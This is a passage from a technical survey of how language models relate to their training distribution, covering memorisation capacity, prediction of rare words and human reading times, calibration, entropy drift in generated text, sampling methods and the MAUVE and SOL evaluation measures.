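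In *Hubble*, Wei, Godbole and colleagues (2025) avoided this problem by choosing at random how often each text appeared. They inserted book passages, invented biographies and test questions up to 256 times each into 100 or 500 billion tokens of web text, then trained models with 1 and 8 billion parameters on the result. They left out other texts of the same kinds, which show how well a model can predict a passage it has not seen.

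The larger model memorised more from the same number of copies of a text, and its memorisation became measurable after fewer copies. In the 100-billion-token run, repetition affected the larger model's loss on Wikipedia passages at 4 copies, but had no clear effect on exact reproduction until 16. A fixed number of copies had less effect in the larger corpus, so memorisation depends on how often a text occurs relative to the rest of the corpus.

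Timing also affected memorisation. When Wei and colleagues inserted the texts only during the first quarter of training, the finished 1-billion-parameter model showed no memorisation of them. Inserting them only in the last quarter produced more memorisation than spreading them over the whole run. A model can evidently lose a memorised text if training no longer includes it, so what the finished model retains depends on more than the number of copies in the corpus.

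### Capacity in bits per parameter

To measure the most a model can store, Morris and colleagues trained models on random strings. Each string had 64 tokens drawn independently and uniformly from a vocabulary of 2,048, so each token carries log₂ 2,048 = 11 bits and each string carries 704. Learning one string doesn't help a model predict another, so any reduction below 11 bits per token must come from memorisation. No reference model is needed because the source is known exactly.

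As the number of strings grew, the total information stored rose and then levelled off at a maximum, which the team took as the model's capacity. A model with 6.86 million parameters stored about 25 million bits, enough for about 36,000 complete strings. Across models with up to about 20 million parameters, capacity grew almost in proportion to size, at about 3.6 bits per parameter. Storing each parameter as a 32-bit number instead of a 16-bit one raised the average only from 3.51 to 3.83 bits per parameter.

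The number of bits a model can memorise per parameter depends on the task and the training. *Meta-memorization and memorization scaling laws in transformers* (Nguyen, Norman and Reddy, 2026) found 0.5 to 1 bit per parameter using random binary sequences, some of them far more frequent than others. *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* (2026) found about 0.78 bits per parameter in a test with random labels. How often a model sees each example probably explains some of the variation. Zeyuan Allen-Zhu and Yuanzhi Li trained models on invented biographies and found 2 bits per parameter when each fact appeared 1,000 times, but only 1 bit when it appeared 100 times.

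Basareh, Sanjay and colleagues (2026), in *How Much Information Can We Fit inside a Transformer?*, dispute that capacity grows only linearly. They searched extensively for good training settings and found that the number of random facts a tiny model could store grew exponentially with its width. But their parameter count leaves out the table of token vectors, which grows with the number of facts because new facts bring new names. The result therefore does not show that total storage grows faster than the total number of parameters. Storage cannot outgrow the parameter count indefinitely, because a 16-bit parameter can hold at most 16 bits of information.

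### What happens when the data exceed the capacity

Morris and colleagues repeated the experiment with deduplicated web text. When the training set was small, models memorised it. As the set grew past their capacity, measured memorisation and the loss on held-out text both fell. One explanation is that a model that cannot store every text separately has to use patterns that many texts share. Part of the drop in measured memorisation may be due to the method, because the reference model gave a higher probability than the small model to more and more of the texts.

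A separate test that needs no reference model supports the main conclusion. Models trained on large datasets reproduced training passages at almost exactly the same rate as unseen passages, so nearly all successful extraction was due to prediction rather than memorisation. Morris and colleagues also tried to tell from the loss alone whether a text had been in the training set. For a model with 1.5 billion parameters, this method scored an almost perfect 0.96 with 19 million training sequences, but only 0.55 with 171 million, close to the 0.5 expected from guessing.

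Large models train on far more information than they can store, as a rough calculation for Meta's Llama 3 8B shows. The model has 8 billion parameters. At 3.6 bits per parameter, it could store about 29 billion bits, or 3.6 gigabytes. It trained on about 15 trillion tokens. If the entropy of text is 1.82 nats (about 2.6 bits) per token, as Besiroglu and colleagues estimated, the training set contains about 39 trillion bits that even a perfect predictor could not supply. That is more than a thousand times the model's capacity. The table adds two Pythia models, which trained on far less text.

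| Model | Training tokens | Estimated capacity (billion bits) | Information in the training set (billion bits) | Largest share the model could store |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia 70M | 300 billion | 0.25 | 790 | 0.03% |
| Pythia 12B | 300 billion | 43 | 790 | 5.5% |
| Llama 3 8B | 15 trillion | 29 | 39,000 | 0.07% |

The calculation applies a capacity measured on small models to one several hundred times larger, and it treats all the text as new. But its conclusion would hold even if the estimate of capacity or of entropy were inaccurate. Even at the limit of 16 bits per parameter, the 8-billion-parameter model could store only about 0.3% of the information in its training set. For the training set to fit at 3.6 bits per parameter, the entropy of text would have to be below 0.002 bits per token. A model also needs some of its capacity for grammar, facts and other patterns that help with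 new text.

### Where the sample and the source part

A model with limited capacity can still memorise some passages completely, and the training objective favours those that recur. Suppose a passage contains 100 bits that cannot be predicted from general patterns. Storing it uses about 100 bits of capacity whether it occurs once or a thousand times, but reduces the total training loss by 100 bits for each occurrence. In experiments by Nguyen and colleagues, models memorised random sequences roughly in order of frequency.

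Larger models can get further down this order because they have more capacity, and they also need fewer repetitions of each sequence. Nguyen and colleagues attributed this partly to models getting better at memorising with practice. When they replaced all the training sequences with new random ones halfway through a run, models learned the new set faster than the first, and their largest one-layer model memorised some sequences after a single presentation. The models had evidently learned reusable ways of storing sequences, even though the sequences had no pattern in common.

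A larger model can therefore move closer to both the source and the sample. As the Pythia models grow from 70 million to 12 billion parameters, their loss on new text falls, and *Beyond Frequency* (2025) reports that they reproduce about three times as many training sequences. The two kinds of learning also overlap during training. *Don't Forget! Decomposing the Training Dynamics of Memorization in Language Models* (2026) finds that by about step 5,000 of 143,000, Pythia models could already produce over 80% of the tokens in the passages they would eventually memorise. Their scores on a grammar test levelled off at about the same point.

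Fitting the training sample rarely conflicts with matching its source when a text occurs once in a very large corpus, because the model can store little of that text and lowers its loss mostly by learning general patterns. The two goals conflict when a passage is repeated more often in the sample than in the source. A software licence appears in thousands of files, so a model that recites it also matches the source. But if a crawler happened to save a news article 200 times, or developers repeated a document to make better use of it, fresh text from the source would contain it far less often. The probability that lowers the training loss is then too high for the source. Carlini and colleagues conclude more generally that larger models are more likely to learn such peculiarities of a dataset.

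Removing duplicates brings the two targets closer together but does not make them identical. Models trained on a web corpus memorised 3.6% of the sequences that occurred in it fewer than 35 times, while models trained on the same corpus without exact duplicates memorised 1.2% of those sequences. Removing exact duplicates did not reduce memorisation of sequences repeated more than about 100 times, probably because many near-copies remained.

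Some evidence also suggests that larger models favour the sample when they learn new material. *Latent Taxonomies* (2026) gave Pythia models additional training and measured how quickly they memorised the new material and how well they extended what they had learned to related categories. The larger models memorised faster but generalised more slowly. The comparison of generalisation covers only the first 1,000 steps, so the larger models may catch up with more training.

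## Frequent and rare text

A model's loss is an average over all the text in a test set, so common contexts affect it far more than rare ones. A larger model can therefore have a smaller KL divergence from the source even if its predictions for some rare kinds of text get worse.

Suppose a source has only two contexts. The common one makes up 99% of the text, and token A follows it with probability 0.6 and token B with probability 0.4. The rare one makes up the other 1%, and tokens C and D are equally likely to follow it.

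| Model | Probability for A in the common context | Probability for C in the rare context | KL divergence, common context (nats) | KL divergence, rare context (nats) | Average (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smaller | 0.75 | 0.60 | 0.054 | 0.020 | 0.054 |
| Larger | 0.65 | 0.95 | 0.005 | 0.830 | 0.014 |

The larger model's average divergence is about a quarter of the smaller model's, but its divergence in the rare context is 40 times as large.

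LeBrun, Sordoni and O'Donnell (2022) point out in *Evaluating Distributional Distortion in Neural Language Modeling* that people constantly produce sentences nobody has produced before, and that these individually improbable sentences together make up much of the language. An error that affected all rare text would therefore raise the loss noticeably, but one confined to a single kind of rare text, such as a minor dialect or a specialised notation, would barely change it.

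### What models learn first

Early in training, models learn the patterns that occur most often. Michaelov, Levy and Bergen (2025), in *Language Model Behavioral Phases are Consistent Across Architecture, Training Data, and Scale*, measured how much of a model's behaviour three simple properties of a word can explain:

- its frequency in the training data;
- its n-gram probability, which depends only on the few words before it. The 5-gram probability of "mat" after "cat sat on the" comes from counting how often "mat" follows those four words in the corpus;
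- its similarity in meaning to the context, measured by comparing word vectors from an older program, fastText.

The team examined 1,418 snapshots of models, including the Pythia models from 14 million to 12 billion parameters, reproductions of GPT-2, and small models of three architectures that the team trained itself. The test words came from web sentences that were not in any of the models' training data. For each snapshot, a linear regression predicted the log-probability of each word from its frequency, 5-gram probability and similarity to the context.

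At its best, the regression explained 86% to 98% of the variance, depending on the model. This peak came early in training, when the models predicted words mostly by their frequency. The fit then worsened as the models learned to use more of the context. It fell most for the largest models, but even for them the regression still explained more than 50% of the variance.

The predictions of all the architectures correlated most strongly with word frequency at first, then with the probabilities of two-word sequences, then with those of longer ones. A correlation with similarity in meaning appeared within the first 10 to 100 steps and lasted throughout training.

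By the end of training, small and large models matched 5-gram probabilities about equally well, but the larger models had moved further from word frequency and short n-grams. Michaelov and colleagues suggest that small models may depend on short sequences because they lack the capacity to learn more complex relations. The larger Pythia models also went through the phases earlier, but the larger of the two GPT-2 models went through them later.

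These correlations describe how models predict but don't measure how far the models are from the source. The source's own probabilities would also correlate with word frequencies and n-gram counts, because those counts come from a sample of it. In large models, the variance that the three properties don't explain could come from better use of context or from errors, but the falling loss implies that at least some of it comes from better use of context.

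Michaelov and colleagues also found that models give frequent words more probability than their 5-gram probabilities suggest. Even a perfect predictor might seem biased toward frequent words on this test, because most five-word sequences are too rare for their counts to be reliable.

### Do larger models predict rare words better?

The example at the start of this section is possible but does not seem to be typical. Oh, Yue and Schuler (2024), in *Frequency Explains the Inverse Correlation of Large Language Models' Size, Training Data*, sorted the words of several English texts into five groups by frequency and tracked their surprisal under the eight Pythia models during training. Surprisal is the negative log-probability of the word that occurs, so it is high when the model gave that word a low probability.

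For the first 256 steps, the models mainly improved on frequent words. They then began to predict rarer words. Model size made little difference until about step 1,000. From step 2,000, the larger models did better than the smaller ones, and by the end of training the gap between sizes was widest for the rarest words.

Larger models seem to predict rare words better partly by using more distant context. Cutting the context to the last 49, 24 or 9 tokens raised surprisal on rare words more in the larger models. The larger models had also learned stronger associations between nearby words.

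Low surprisal on rare words does not by itself show that a model is close to the source. It is measured only where a rare word occurred, so a model could achieve it by giving rare words too much probability everywhere. That is unlikely to explain the trend, since the larger models also had a lower loss on the texts as a whole.

A more direct test requires a source whose probabilities are known, and LeBrun and colleagues created one. They trained a GPT-2-style model on 1.5 million sentences from the web and used its output as an artificial language. Because they could calculate the exact probability p(x) of any sentence x in this language, they could compare it with the probability q(x) from a new model trained on a million sentences of the output:

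error(x) = log q(x) − log p(x)

Averaged over sentences drawn from the source, this error is the negative KL divergence, so any imperfect model must underestimate the probability of such sentences on average. The finding that the underestimation was worse for rarer sentences is more informative. Length may explain part of it, since long sentences tend to be less probable and have more tokens on which errors can accumulate.

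Model size made little difference in this experiment. A model of about 355 million parameters did only slightly better than one of about 124 million, mostly within the margin of error. The small training set may be the reason. When the team instead supplied new sentences throughout training, up to 30 million in total, the errors shrank and then levelled off.

If models give real sentences too little probability, they must give other sequences too much. LeBrun and colleagues looked for the missing probability by repeatedly swapping, deleting, inserting or replacing random tokens in the test sentences. After enough changes, the model gave the garbled sentences more probability than the source did. The training objective penalises this kind of error only indirectly.

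A model trained repeatedly on the same million sentences assigned them almost exactly their true probabilities after about five passes, but it still underestimated the probabilities of new sentences.

The artificial language should have been easier to learn than human language, because its source was a network of the same type as most of the models. But these models were small and were trained on little text by current standards, so the point at which their errors levelled off is weak evidence of where errors would level off for models trained on trillions of tokens.

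### Reading times

People tend to read predictable words faster, so psychologists use surprisal from language models to predict how long readers spend on each word. For years, better language models gave better predictions. In *Why Does Surprisal From Larger Transformer-Based Language Models Provide a Poorer Fit*, Oh and Schuler (2022) found that better models gave worse predictions. They tested 17 models from three families, with 124 million to 66 billion parameters, on two datasets. One came from 181 people who pressed a button to see each word of a story, and the other recorded the eye movements of 10 people reading newspaper editorials.

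In every model family, surprisal from the smallest model most improved a regression predicting reading times that already included basic factors such as word length. The improvement shrank with each increase in model size. Regressions using the larger models predicted reading times that were too short for nouns and adjectives, especially names, and too long for function words such as conjunctions.

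The amount of training data has a similar effect. Oh and Schuler (2023), in *Transformer-Based Language Model Surprisal Predicts Human Reading Times Best*, found that surprisal from most models fit human reading times best after about two billion training tokens, or around step 1,000 for Pythia.

Rare words seem to explain much of the trend. Oh and colleagues found the same effect of model size in four model families and four reading datasets, and it was strongest for the rarest fifth of words. Larger models predict these words much better than readers do. One of the texts was a 1920 Agatha Christie novel, which a model could have seen in training, but *The Inverse Scaling Effect of Pre-Trained Language Model Surprisal* (2025) argues that such leakage does not cause the effect.

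A model can fit text closely and still match readers' expectations poorly. For example, a name in a passage might have a true probability of 0.5 given everything before it, while a reader who has forgotten an earlier clue might expect it with a probability of only 0.05.

| | Probability of the name | Surprisal (nats) |
|---|---|---|
| Source | 0.50 | 0.69 |
| Larger model | 0.40 | 0.92 |
| Smaller model | 0.10 | 2.30 |
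| Reader | 0.05 | 3.00 |

The larger model is closer to the source than the smaller one is, but further from the reader. Oh and Linzen (2025) argue in *To model human linguistic prediction, make LLMs less superhuman* that real models differ from readers in this way because they train on far more text, remember more of it, and have better short-term memory for the current passage. They propose giving models more human-like memory, which would make them better at simulating readers but probably worse at predicting text.

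Michaelov and Levy (2026), in *N-gram-like Language Models Predict Naturalistic Reading Time Best*, offer a more specific explanation. They argue that reading times depend mainly on short word sequences, because the eyes usually leave a word before the brain has fully combined the earlier words into a meaning. Pythia snapshots whose surprisal more closely matched two-word probabilities also better predicted the time readers first spent on each word, with a correlation between the two measures of 0.97 in one dataset and 0.99 in another. However, both measures rise and fall during training, so anything else that peaked at the same time would also show a high correlation.

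The mismatch also depends on which layers researchers use. In *Large Language Models Are Human-Like Internally*, Kuribayashi, Oseki and colleagues (2025) converted the vectors from a model's intermediate layers directly into word probabilities, skipping the later layers. With these probabilities, larger models fitted human data at least as well as smaller ones. On the button-pressing data, surprisal from layers 20 to 40% of the way through the network improved the regression more than three times as much as surprisal from the final fifth. For a slower task in which people chose between two possible next words, the later layers worked best.

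### Probability calibration

A model can be well calibrated even if it is far from the source. Calibration means that tokens appear about as often as the model predicts. For example, tokens given a probability of 70% should come next about 70% of the time.

Suppose two contexts are equally common, and token A follows with probability 0.9 in one and 0.1 in the other. A model that always gives A a probability of 0.5 is perfectly calibrated, because A follows half the time overall. But its KL divergence from the source is 0.368 nats in each context. A model that predicts every token at its overall frequency in the language, whatever the context, has the same weakness on a larger scale.

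Ravanbakhsh, Nitchi and Ngo (2026), in *Scaling Laws of Ensemble Uncertainty in Language Models*, show how calibration relates to excess loss. Let c be the actual distribution of next tokens over all the contexts in which a model makes the same prediction q. Then

excess loss = average D(c‖q) + missing information

The average divergence from c to q is the calibration error. The missing information is how much the context would still reduce our uncertainty about the next token if we already knew the model's prediction. In the example, the calibration error is zero, and all 0.368 nats are missing information.

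Base models of very different sizes are well calibrated by the usual test. Ravanbakhsh and colleagues took each model's most probable next token and grouped these predictions by the probability the model gave them. In each group, they compared the average probability with the share of correct predictions. The average gap was between 0.4 and 1.6 percentage points for Pythia models from 14 million to 12 billion parameters, and between 0.6 and 1.3 points for Qwen2.5 models from 0.5 to 72 billion. Qwen2.5's gap was about 0.8 points smaller at 72 billion parameters than at 0.5 billion, but there was no clear difference between 14 and 72 billion.

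The team also tried to correct each model's probabilities without using the context. Across 45 public models, these corrections reduced the loss on new text by less than 0.34%. A better correction might still reveal larger calibration errors. But we should expect training on cross-entropy loss to produce good calibration, since a consistently overconfident model could reduce its loss just by making its probabilities less extreme.

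The smallest Pythia models have a large excess loss despite good calibration. At 14 million parameters, their average loss on recent web text was 0.915 nats per byte. Ravanbakhsh and colleagues estimate that the entropy of this text is at most 0.334 nats per byte, so at least 64% of the loss would be excess. At 410 million parameters, the loss was 0.588 nats per byte, of which at least 43% would be excess. If calibration errors are as small as the tests suggest, larger models get closer to the source mostly by using more of the information in the context.

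An average calibration score can hide errors on rare text, just as an average loss can. Suppose a model is perfectly calibrated on 99% of text, but in the other 1% it gives a probability of 0.95 to a token that follows only half the time. Its calibration gap is 45 points in those contexts but only 0.45 points overall, which would put it among the best-calibrated Pythia models. Increasing model size may also help less on difficult text. Ravanbakhsh and colleagues found that disagreement between seeds shrinks more slowly with size for tokens that are hard to predict, and *On the Entropy Calibration of Language Models* (2025) reports that a related calibration error in generated text shrinks more slowly on datasets where rare events make up more of the data.

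## Whether generated text follows the data distribution

The loss measures how well a model predicts the next token of a text that a person wrote. When a model generates text, it predicts each token from its own earlier tokens. One odd token may create a context unlike anything in the training data, which makes further odd tokens more likely. A model can therefore predict human text very well and still generate text that does not resemble it.

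*Calibration, Entropy Rates, and Memory in Language Models* (Braverman, Chen and colleagues, 2019) describes an extreme case. Suppose a model matches the source perfectly, except that at each step it has a 1 in 1,000 chance of switching to random words for the rest of the text. On human text, this flaw adds only about 0.001 nats per token to the loss. But when the model generates 1,000-token texts, 63% of them will contain a switch, and on average 37% of the tokens will be random.

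### Entropy calibration

Entropy calibration compares a model's uncertainty about its own text with its loss on human text. A model q is entropy calibrated if

average of −log q(x) over generated text = average of −log q(x) over human text

The left side is the model's entropy and the right side is its loss. If the model matches the source, the two sides are equal because both are averages over the same distribution. A model whose entropy is too high tends to generate incoherent text, and one whose entropy is too low tends to repeat itself.

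A gap between entropy and loss proves that a model differs from the source, but an entropy-calibrated model can also be far from the source. For example, a model that ignores context and draws every token according to its overall frequency has equal entropy and loss, but it generates incoherent text. The good probability calibration of base models does not rule out a gap, because researchers measured that calibration on contexts that people wrote.

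How large can the gap become in a model with a low loss? Steven Cao, Gregory Valiant and Percy Liang summarise a bound from Braverman and colleagues in *On the Entropy Calibration of Language Models*. If the excess loss is ε per token, the gap at step t can be as large as

ε + √(εt)

The gap can grow with the length of the text because the divergence adds up across tokens. If a model's excess loss is ε nats per token, the KL divergence from the source to the model reaches εt over t tokens. By Pinsker's inequality, averages under the two distributions can differ by an amount proportional to the square root of that divergence. With an excess loss of 0.001 nats per token, the gap could be 0.32 nats at token 100 and 1.0 nats at token 1,000.

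This short form leaves out a factor that depends on the size of the vocabulary. Suppose the model in the example above has a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens and an entropy of 3 nats per token before it switches. Its excess loss is also about 0.001 nats, but the gap at the last token is about 4.9 nats. The full bound allows an average gap of about 15 nats. That is more than the entropy of a completely random choice among 50,000 tokens (10.8 nats), so the bound rules nothing out. Real models have a much larger excess loss, judging by the scaling-law fits. A low loss therefore guarantees almost nothing about the long texts a model will generate, and only measurements can show how far models drift.

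Braverman and colleagues found substantial drift in all four models they tested. They reported perplexity, which is e raised to the power of the loss or entropy in nats. GPT-2 had a perplexity of 23.7 on human text and 61.2 on its own text, a gap of 0.95 nats per token. The other three models, which were older designs or trained on smaller corpora, had higher perplexities on human text but smaller gaps of 0.21 to 0.51 nats.

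### Tokens seen only once

Cao and colleagues study whether this drift should shrink as models and datasets grow. They use a deliberately simple model of generation in which all the drift comes from tokens that occurred exactly once in training.

The tokens in this model follow a power law, so the token of rank i has a probability proportional to 1/i^α. A larger α means rare tokens make up less of the text. The model trains on m tokens drawn independently from this distribution and stores how often each one occurred. It then generates text by drawing tokens at their observed frequencies. If it draws a token that occurred only once in training, it derails, and every later token comes from a distribution with higher entropy. The idea is that a model has learned too little about such a token to continue sensibly from it.

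The chance of derailing at each step is the number of different tokens seen exactly once, divided by m. To see how this changes with more data, note that a token is likely to occur about once if its probability is near 1/m. Under the power law, such tokens have ranks near m^(1/α), and the number of them grows in the same proportion. Dividing by m gives

chance of derailing per step ∝ m^(1/α − 1)

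If the chance of derailing at each step is small, the probability of having derailed by step t is roughly t times that chance, so the average entropy rises linearly with the text's length. The total extra entropy grows roughly with the square of the length.

More data makes each known token more familiar, but it also adds new rare tokens. When α is close to 1, new tokens appear almost as fast as the old ones become familiar.

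| α | Exponent of m | Increase in data needed to halve the chance of derailing |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | −0.50 | 4 times |
| 1.5 | −0.33 | 8 times |
| 1.25 | −0.20 | 32 times |
| 1.1 | −0.09 | about 2,000 times |

Word frequencies in human text follow a power law with α close to 1. The formula assumes an unlimited vocabulary, but the chance of derailing fell only slightly faster in simulations with a finite one.

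Real language models do not draw tokens independently, and they can often continue sensibly after a rare word. Cao and colleagues suggest that the argument still applies if ideas and situations are as unevenly distributed as words, because a larger corpus will always contain some that occur only once. They offer this as an intuition, and their experiments do not test the mechanism.

### Drift in models from 0.4 to 72 billion parameters

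The team measured the trend in 19 real base models from the Pythia, Llama 2, Llama 3 and Qwen2.5 families, ranging from 410 million to 72 billion parameters. Each model continued 5,000 Wikipedia passages from WikiText, 5,000 short stories from a Reddit writing forum and 5,000 solutions to programming problems. For each text, the model received 128 tokens of the human version, plus the writing prompt or programming problem if there was one, and generated up to 1,024 more tokens.

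The models' entropy was close to their loss at the start of a continuation. The entropy then rose steadily as they generated more text, while the loss on the human continuations stayed flat or fell slightly. Entropy rose at about the same rate in large and small models on prose, but more slowly in larger models on code.

The team then fitted a power law to the average gap as a function of model size. An exponent of zero means the gap doesn't change with size, and a more negative exponent means it shrinks faster as models grow.

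| Dataset | α of its tokens | Predicted exponent | Llama 2 and Pythia | Llama 3 and Qwen2.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WikiText | 0.918 | 0.089 | about 0 | about −0.13 |
| Stories | 1.114 | −0.10 | about 0 | about −0.13 |
| Code | 1.5 | −0.33 | about −0.2 | about −0.35 |

Even with the better exponent for prose, halving the gap would take a model about 200 times as large. For code, where the exponent is −0.35, it would take about 7 times as many parameters, similar to the increase needed to halve the parameter term of the Chinchilla law. Since the loss on prose falls with size while the gap barely changes, the entropy of generated prose must fall by nearly as much as the loss. Larger models therefore generate less random text, but it is still more random than their loss on human text would imply.

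The measured exponents are in the same order as the predictions, with code improving fastest. But there are only three datasets, and just one contains code, so something else that distinguishes code from prose could explain the difference. Cao and colleagues say that establishing the relationship would require more datasets. The prediction for WikiText is also hard to interpret. Taken literally, it means the gap grows with more data, but the formula does not apply when α is below 1.

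Another problem is that the theory concerns the amount of training data, while the experiment varies model size. Model size can stand in for data only if developers increase both together. The Pythia models all trained on the same amount of text, so the theory doesn't predict that the larger ones will drift less. On prose they didn't, which is consistent with the theory, but on code they did, which suggests that model size matters in a way the theory leaves out.

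The difference between older and newer families has no clear explanation either. Cao and colleagues speculate that developers of the newer families finish training with a stage on higher-quality, less varied text. But the full training details are public only for Pythia, so nobody outside the companies can separate the effects of size, amount of data and choice of data in the other three families.

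### Truncated sampling

The usual remedy for drift is to keep the program from drawing the improbable tokens that are most likely to derail a text. Top-k sampling keeps only the k most probable tokens at each step. Nucleus sampling, also called top-p, keeps the smallest set of tokens whose probabilities add up to at least p. Suppose four tokens have probabilities of 0.50, 0.30, 0.15 and 0.05. With p = 0.9, nucleus sampling drops the last token and rescales the others to about 0.53, 0.32 and 0.16.

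Truncation also makes it impossible to generate some things that people write. If a dropped token has nonzero probability under the source distribution, the KL divergence from the source to the truncated model is infinite.

Lowering the temperature is a gentler change. The program raises each probability to the power 1/τ, where τ is the temperature, and rescales the results to sum to one. For example, if the model has learned exactly the true probabilities of 0.6 for token A and 0.4 for token B, a temperature of 0.5 changes them to 0.69 and 0.31. The entropy falls from 0.673 to 0.617 nats, but the loss rises from 0.673 to 0.692. The model is now overconfident at this step, but it is less likely to draw a token that spoils the rest of the text.

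Cao and colleagues found the same trade-off in real models at temperatures from 0.8 to 0.95. A similar temperature closed the gap for models of different sizes, which may explain why people truncate about as much with large models as with small ones. The researchers describe the downside as reduced diversity, because a model can have a low loss only if it gives reasonable probability to everything people might write.

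Text also gets worse when its entropy is too low. The team sorted excerpts generated by a 14-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model by entropy. Those around 2.5 nats per token mostly read like ordinary prose, while those near 5 nats and above were incoherent. Those below 1 nat were repetitive, like one long list of tropical storms, or copied passages from the training data.

### Post-training

Post-training also lowers entropy and raises the loss on human text. This is unsurprising, since its objectives reward helpful or correct answers, and a model can often get more reward by concentrating on a few good answers than by covering everything a person might have written.

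In the Qwen2.5 family, instruction tuning lowered entropy and raised loss more in larger models. The largest tuned models ended with less entropy than loss, whereas the base models had more. In Llama 3, instruction tuning instead seemed to widen the gap between entropy and loss, although the team suspected that the models' tokenizer was set up incorrectly. Developers also tune models in different ways, so these comparisons cannot isolate the effect of size.

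*Pretrained Persona Mixture Models and Tandem Models for Human Simulation* (Kang, Wright and colleagues, 2026) compared seven base models of 7 to 24 billion parameters with their instruction-tuned versions. The models wrote a person's next turn in conversations from five collections, including Reddit threads, chatbot logs and dialogues about practical tasks. Human turns were about as predictable to the base models as the turns those models wrote themselves. The tuned models' own turns were highly predictable to them, and the human turns were much less so.

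Kang and colleagues explain this by treating a base model as a mixture of possible speakers:

p(next turn | conversation) = Σ p(speaker | conversation) × p(next turn | speaker, conversation)

The probability of a reply is a sum over all the people who could be taking part in the conversation. A short conversation could involve many different people, so a model that matches the data distribution has to produce varied replies, including confused, rude and off-topic ones. Instruction tuning trains the model to answer in one consistent voice, and a prompt asking it to imitate a user doesn't fully undo this.

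Entropy nearly matches loss in these base models, probably because conversational turns are usually short. In the drift that Cao and colleagues measured, entropy starts close to loss and diverges only as the text goes on. The match also doesn't show that the base models reproduce the distribution of human replies, since a model that ignored the conversation altogether could pass the same test. The comparison between base and tuned models is more informative, although the tuned models also received different prompts.

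Any convergence of larger models toward their training distribution therefore applies to base models. After post-training, a larger model's output can be further from human text than that of its base version or a smaller post-trained model.

### Calibration without a higher loss

Truncation and instruction tuning both reduce entropy but raise the loss, although in theory the increase is avoidable. Braverman and colleagues proved that applying a temperature to whole texts, instead of to one token at a time, can make entropy equal loss without raising the loss. The adjusted model gives each text a probability proportional to q(x)^(1/τ), where q(x) is the original model's probability and τ is chosen to minimise the loss on human text. At that minimum, the average of log q is the same over the adjusted model's text and human text, which makes the adjusted model's entropy equal to its loss. Because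 τ = 1 would leave the model unchanged, the best τ cannot give a higher loss than the original.

Suppose a text begins with A (probability 0.6) or B (probability 0.4). Only one continuation is possible after A, while 100 equally likely ones are possible after B. Applying a temperature of 0.5 to the first token alone reduces the probability of B to 0.31. Applying it to whole texts squares the probability of each text before normalizing. The single text beginning with A then has weight 0.6² = 0.36, and the 100 texts beginning with B have a total weight of 100 × 0.004² = 0.0016, so the probability of B falls to 0.004. The whole-text adjustment mainly suppresses tokens that lead to very uncertain continuations, as derailing tokens do. It would also suppress tokens with many legitimate continuations, but if people often wrote such texts, this would raise the loss, and the best τ would be closer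 to 1.

Nobody can compute this adjustment exactly, because it requires adding up the adjusted probabilities of all possible texts. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are about 10^4,699 possible texts of 1,000 tokens.

Cao and colleagues replace the impossible sum with a prediction. At each step t, their method gives every candidate token the score

(1 + a) × log q(token | context) − a × (expected entropy of the rest of the text after this token)

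where a is a number fitted for that step. The softmax function then turns the scores into probabilities. In the example above, setting a to 1 gives B the same probability of 0.004.

The method works backwards from the last token. At each step, it chooses the value of a that minimises the loss, then trains a predictor of the remaining entropy for use at the preceding token. Cao and colleagues prove that the final model's loss is no higher than the original's, and that its entropy and loss differ per token only by an amount that depends on the prediction and fitting errors. The proof assumes that some procedure can train accurate predictors. This is plausible for neural networks, but the team did not test it.

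The computation would take polynomial time, which counts as feasible in theory, but it would still be enormous. The method needs a separate predictor for every combination of step and candidate token. For texts of 1,000 tokens and a vocabulary of 50,000, that is 50 million predictors, and training each one would require generating many continuations.

A version by Braverman and colleagues needs less computation and looks only one token ahead. On an LSTM, an older type of network, it lowered the perplexity of long generated texts by almost 20 points. It guarantees a match only in the entropy one step ahead, so errors that build up over longer distances can remain.

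### MAUVE and later measures

Entropy calibration reduces human text and generated text to one number each. *MAUVE* (Pillutla, Swayamdipta and colleagues, 2021) compares samples of the two more directly. A separate language model turns each text into a vector, and a clustering program sorts the vectors from both samples into groups, 500 by default. The measure then compares how often human and generated texts fall into each group.

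A model can fail by producing text that people rarely write or by not producing text that people do write. The divergences D(Q‖P) and D(P‖Q) measure these two errors, where P is the frequency of human texts in each group and Q is the frequency of generated texts. But D(Q‖P) is infinite if any group has generated texts and no human ones, and D(P‖Q) is infinite in the reverse case. MAUVE avoids this by comparing both P and Q with mixtures of the two. It plots the two errors for every possible mixture as a curve. The score is the area under the curve, which is between 0 and 1 and equals 1 when P and Q are identical.

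With nucleus sampling, the MAUVE scores of the four sizes of GPT-2 on web text were 0.878, 0.915, 0.936 and 0.940, from smallest to largest. Human raters ranked the models in the same order. With sampling directly from the models' probabilities, however, raters preferred the smallest model's text to the second smallest's, and its MAUVE score was also higher. For every model size, scores fell as the generated texts got longer, as expected if errors accumulate.

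For the largest GPT-2, switching from direct to nucleus sampling raised the MAUVE score from 0.88 to 0.94, nearly the same improvement as going from the smallest model to the largest. Yet nucleus sampling makes the KL divergence from the source infinite, because it never uses certain rare words. MAUVE can still improve because it compares only how often texts fall into broad groups, and a sampler can produce every group at the right frequency without those words.

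Later work has found further weaknesses in MAUVE. Kornhardt, Piening and colleagues (2026), in *SOL*, show that a single model's score changes with the number of texts and groups, and is still unstable at 5,000 texts. Standard MAUVE, which uses the vector from the end of each text, also fails to detect random tokens that replace the opening. *Is Your Diffusion Sampler Actually Correct?* (2026) tested samplers on an artificial source with known probabilities, and warns that MAUVE scores can improve even when large errors in the distribution remain.

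Human ratings don't show which measure is right. In *A Statistical Case Against Empirical Human-AI Alignment* (2025), one sampling method had better MAUVE scores than another on three datasets, but human raters consistently rejected its text. The raters judged coherence and fluency, and text can be more fluent than typical human writing while resembling it less.

Another common measure, generative perplexity, scores generated text by its perplexity under a fixed reference model r. Apart from an adjustment for length, the logarithm of this score is

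H(q) + D(q‖r)

A model can therefore improve its score by becoming more repetitive or by imitating the reference model, and the formula does not use the human text. When Kornhardt and colleagues used the second-largest GPT-2 as the reference, that model's own text scored best, at 7.5, compared with 8.5 for text from the largest GPT-2.

Their proposed replacement, SOL, keeps the vector for every token, so each text becomes a cloud of points. It projects the clouds onto many random directions and measures how far the points of one sample would have to move to match the other. If the network that supplies the vectors always gives different texts different clouds, the exact distance is zero only when the two distributions are identical. In their tests, SOL detected altered openings that MAUVE missed, and it agreed better with human rankings. They designed it mainly for diffusion language models,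 which refine a whole text at once and have no exact loss to compare, so it has not yet shown whether today's largest next-token models produce text closer to human writing than smaller ones do.

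## How far models trained on the same data agree in their predictions

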